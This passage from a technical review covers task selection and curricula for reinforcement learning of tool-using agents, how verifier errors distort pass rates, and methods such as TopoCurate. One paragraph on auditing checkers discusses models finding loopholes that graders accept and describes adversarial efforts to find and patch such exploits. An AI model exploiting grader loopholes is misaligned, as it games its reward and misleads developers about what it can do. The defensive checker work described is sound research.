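Another option is to help the agent early in training. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) trains an agent that chooses among 22 image-analysis tools over several turns. At first, the environment often replaces the agent's choice with one of the best tools for that image, without telling the agent. Later it substitutes second-tier tools, and eventually it stops replacing the agent's choices. The substituted tool's name appears in the agent's output, so rewarding that output makes the agent more likely to choose that tool.

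Tool-selection accuracy rose from 41.8% to 72.0% as the help faded. This increase does not separate the effect of the curriculum from that of ordinary training. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which tools work best.

*MATCH* (2026) uses rewards from training to update its estimate of each tool-use task's difficulty, then selects tasks near the limit of the model's current ability.

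In *TopoCurate*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compared a curriculum with plain sampling. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent for customer service in airlines, retail and telecommunications. One version used a curriculum modelled on DUMP, an earlier method that favours tasks whose attempts produce large advantages and tasks that the model has rarely tried. It averaged a 64.7% success rate on Tau2 Bench, a test of such work. This was only 1.5 points higher than the 63.2% average of the version trained on tasks drawn evenly from a band of pass rates.

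### How verifier errors distort the pass rate

All these designs rely on the share of attempts that the verifier passes, which can differ from the share that are correct. With $a$ as the false-positive rate and $b$ as the false-negative rate, averaging the earlier formula for the reward gives an observed pass rate of

$$q = a + (1-a-b)\,p,$$

where $p$ is now the true share of correct attempts. The cases below are calculations from this formula, not measurements, and use a band from 0.25 to 0.75.

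| Task | True rate $p$ | $a$ | $b$ | Observed rate $q$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Kept |
| Never solved | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | Kept |
| Learnable | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Dropped |

Every attempt at the mastered task is correct, so the model can learn only which correct answers the verifier accepts. On the task the model never solves, every rewarded attempt is wrong. The third task is the one worth training on, but the pass-rate band excludes it because the verifier rejects half of the correct attempts.

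Resampling can amplify the effect of a small verifier error rate. Suppose a model has mastered 60% of its tasks, solves another 20% half the time and never solves the rest. The verifier never passes an incorrect attempt but rejects 5% of correct ones at random. With a perfect verifier, dynamic sampling would discard every group from a mastered task. With this verifier, 34% of those groups contain at least one rejection, so dynamic sampling keeps them. They make up about half of each batch, and a correct attempt that is the only rejection in its group gets an advantage of -2.65. The problem grows as the model masters more tasks.

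Published studies report error rates but do not directly count the tasks that a band misplaces. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. If it accepted no wrong answers, a hard problem with a true pass rate of 0.3 would have a measured pass rate of about 0.15, almost exactly as in the table. The verifier was tested outside reinforcement learning, so the same pattern may not appear during training.

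Checker errors also tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight rollouts, although the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of it. Random errors tend to keep mastered tasks in training, while clustered errors, such as repeated rejections of the same notation, can remove tasks.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also suggests that selecting tasks by pass rate can gather faulty ones. The audit covered tasks that a model had failed to solve consistently, and more than half were seriously flawed. Selecting tasks within a pass-rate band also favors those that a model solves inconsistently.

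### Auditing the checker before admitting the task

A developer could try to correct the observed rate by solving the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

Gupta and Joshi describe a way to estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model for a second check. But that rate is an average over many tasks and may be wrong for any one of them. Eight rollouts also give too rough an estimate of a task's pass rate. At an observed rate of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.13, and dividing by $1-a-b = 0.5$ doubles it to 0.25. It makes more sense to test and repair the checker first.

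Answer checkers are easy to test with rewritten keys like those in Xin's audit. Rewrites that change the meaning can be used too, and the checker must reject them. For the refunds task, 1284.5 should pass and 1284.05 should fail.

Developers can also make answers easier to check. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its problems so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, the new problem defines the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19. This avoids most notation problems, although wrong values of $k$, $m$ and $n$ can also add up to 19.

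For code, the developer can find the weakest test suites before training with Zhang's check, which runs sampled programs on stronger tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the false passes.

Ordinary attempts may not reveal a loophole that the model could discover later, so some researchers deliberately attack the checker. Zhang cites tools that search for wrong answers the checker accepts, and systems in which one model looks for exploits while another patches them. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated repair loop, which ran each proposed fix, repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for just $3.60. In another project, strengthening the graders for tool-using agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

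### What solving a task exercises

Even a perfectly measured pass rate would show only how often the model succeeds, not how much it will improve with training. Zhu, Cai and colleagues trained a model on four programming problems, three of which had similar initial pass rates of 12%, 12.5% and 15.6%. After 60 steps, the first had reached 36.7%, the second was still at 12.5%, and the third was at about 80%.

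Developers have few established ways to measure what makes such tasks different. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well developed, but methods for assessing its diversity, complexity and realism are not.

*TopoCurate* tries to fill part of this gap by comparing 16 sampled runs of the same task. It merges turns in which the agent made nearly the same tool call and received nearly the same result. The merged turns become nodes in a graph, with links showing which followed which. For each node $v$, $\Phi(v)$ is the share of runs passing through it that succeeded.

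Suppose eight agents attempt the refunds task. After the crash, four print the data, and three of them succeed. The other four edit the script without looking at the data, and one succeeds. Printing the data then has a $\Phi$ of 0.75, and editing without looking has a $\Phi$ of 0.25. The overall pass rate of 50% doesn't show that this decision separated most of the successes from the failures.

#### Measures for runs and tasks

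Yang, Liu and colleagues use the map to score successful runs for SFT in three ways:

- Recovery rewards a run that enters a state with a low $\Phi$ and then returns to a better one. If an agent edits blindly and gets back to a $\Phi$ of 0.75 two turns later, that recovery scores $(0.75 - 0.25)/2 = 0.25$.
- Efficiency compares the length of the agent's route between two states with the shortest known route, which penalises repeated lookups.
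- Diversity favours successful branches that few other runs took.

For reinforcement learning, they score whole tasks. The error branch ratio is

$$V_{\text{struct}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\text{number of next states from } v \text{ with } \Phi < \epsilon}{\text{number of next states from } v},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of points at which runs diverge and $\epsilon$ is a threshold for likely failure. With a threshold of 0.3, the choice after the crash in the refunds task has one failing branch out of two and contributes 0.5. A high ratio means that the task contains decisions with clear consequences.

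The second task measure, strategic heterogeneity, is meant to count different successful sequences of tool calls. In one example, two telephone-support tasks each had eight successful runs, which used two kinds of solution on the first task and four on the second. However, the published formula divides the number of successful runs by the number sampled, which is the pass rate. Using it as written would favour easier tasks over more varied ones.

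*TopoCurate* applies these measures after the usual filters. It selected about 2,400 of 3,000 candidate runs for SFT. For reinforcement learning, it selected about 480 of 600 tasks, considering only those with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.7. Building the maps added 13% to 18% to the time needed to run and check the attempts.

#### Results

The 32-billion-parameter agent averaged 67.6% on Tau2 Bench, compared with 63.2% without the structural measures and 64.7% with the DUMP curriculum. Its average over four kinds of multi-turn task with unfamiliar tools rose from 28.0% to 33.1%.

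Much of this gain may come from the SFT stage, since structural selection also produced a better starting model for reinforcement learning. A separate experiment started both versions from the same model and changed only the choice of tasks. After 60 steps, structural selection was ahead by 1.0 point on airline tasks, 1.0 on retail and 1.4 on telecommunications. Choosing tasks by structure seems to help, but by much less than the gain in the headline comparison.

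In SFT, the benefit of structural selection was clearest when the training set was small. When each method selected 5% of the available runs, an eight-billion-parameter student scored 38.9% with structural selection and 31.2% with selection by outcome alone. When each selected 20%, the scores were 44.8% and 40.5%.

With the larger training set, the gain was smaller and depended on which measures were used and how they were weighted. Structural selection with all three measures raised the student's score from 45.1% to 47.0%. The score was 43.1% without diversity and 43.5% without efficiency, both lower than with no structural selection. Two other choices of weights gave 46.1% and 45.2%. The second removed almost the entire gain, although Yang, Liu and colleagues describe the method as robust to the weights.

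The maps also rest on limited data. In the airline tasks, an average of 392 turns was reduced to 87 points, so each $\Phi$ came from only four or five turns on average. A state that appears only in one failed run gets a $\Phi$ of 0. Tasks with more failures may therefore have higher error branch ratios, whatever their structure. Comparing tasks with equal pass rates would help separate the effect of structure from that of the failure rate. Verifier errors also affect the map, as they do ProVer's estimates.

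A task score also does not show which decision in a run would benefit from training. *Critical-State RL* (2026) tests individual decisions before training. It checks whether a reward for a decision reflects that decision's effect on the whole task, and whether the model has room to improve there. In one kind of task, a necessary tool becomes available partway through. For Google's Gemma model, the test selected the response after the tool appeared, while Nvidia's Nemotron was trained on the decision before the tool appeared.
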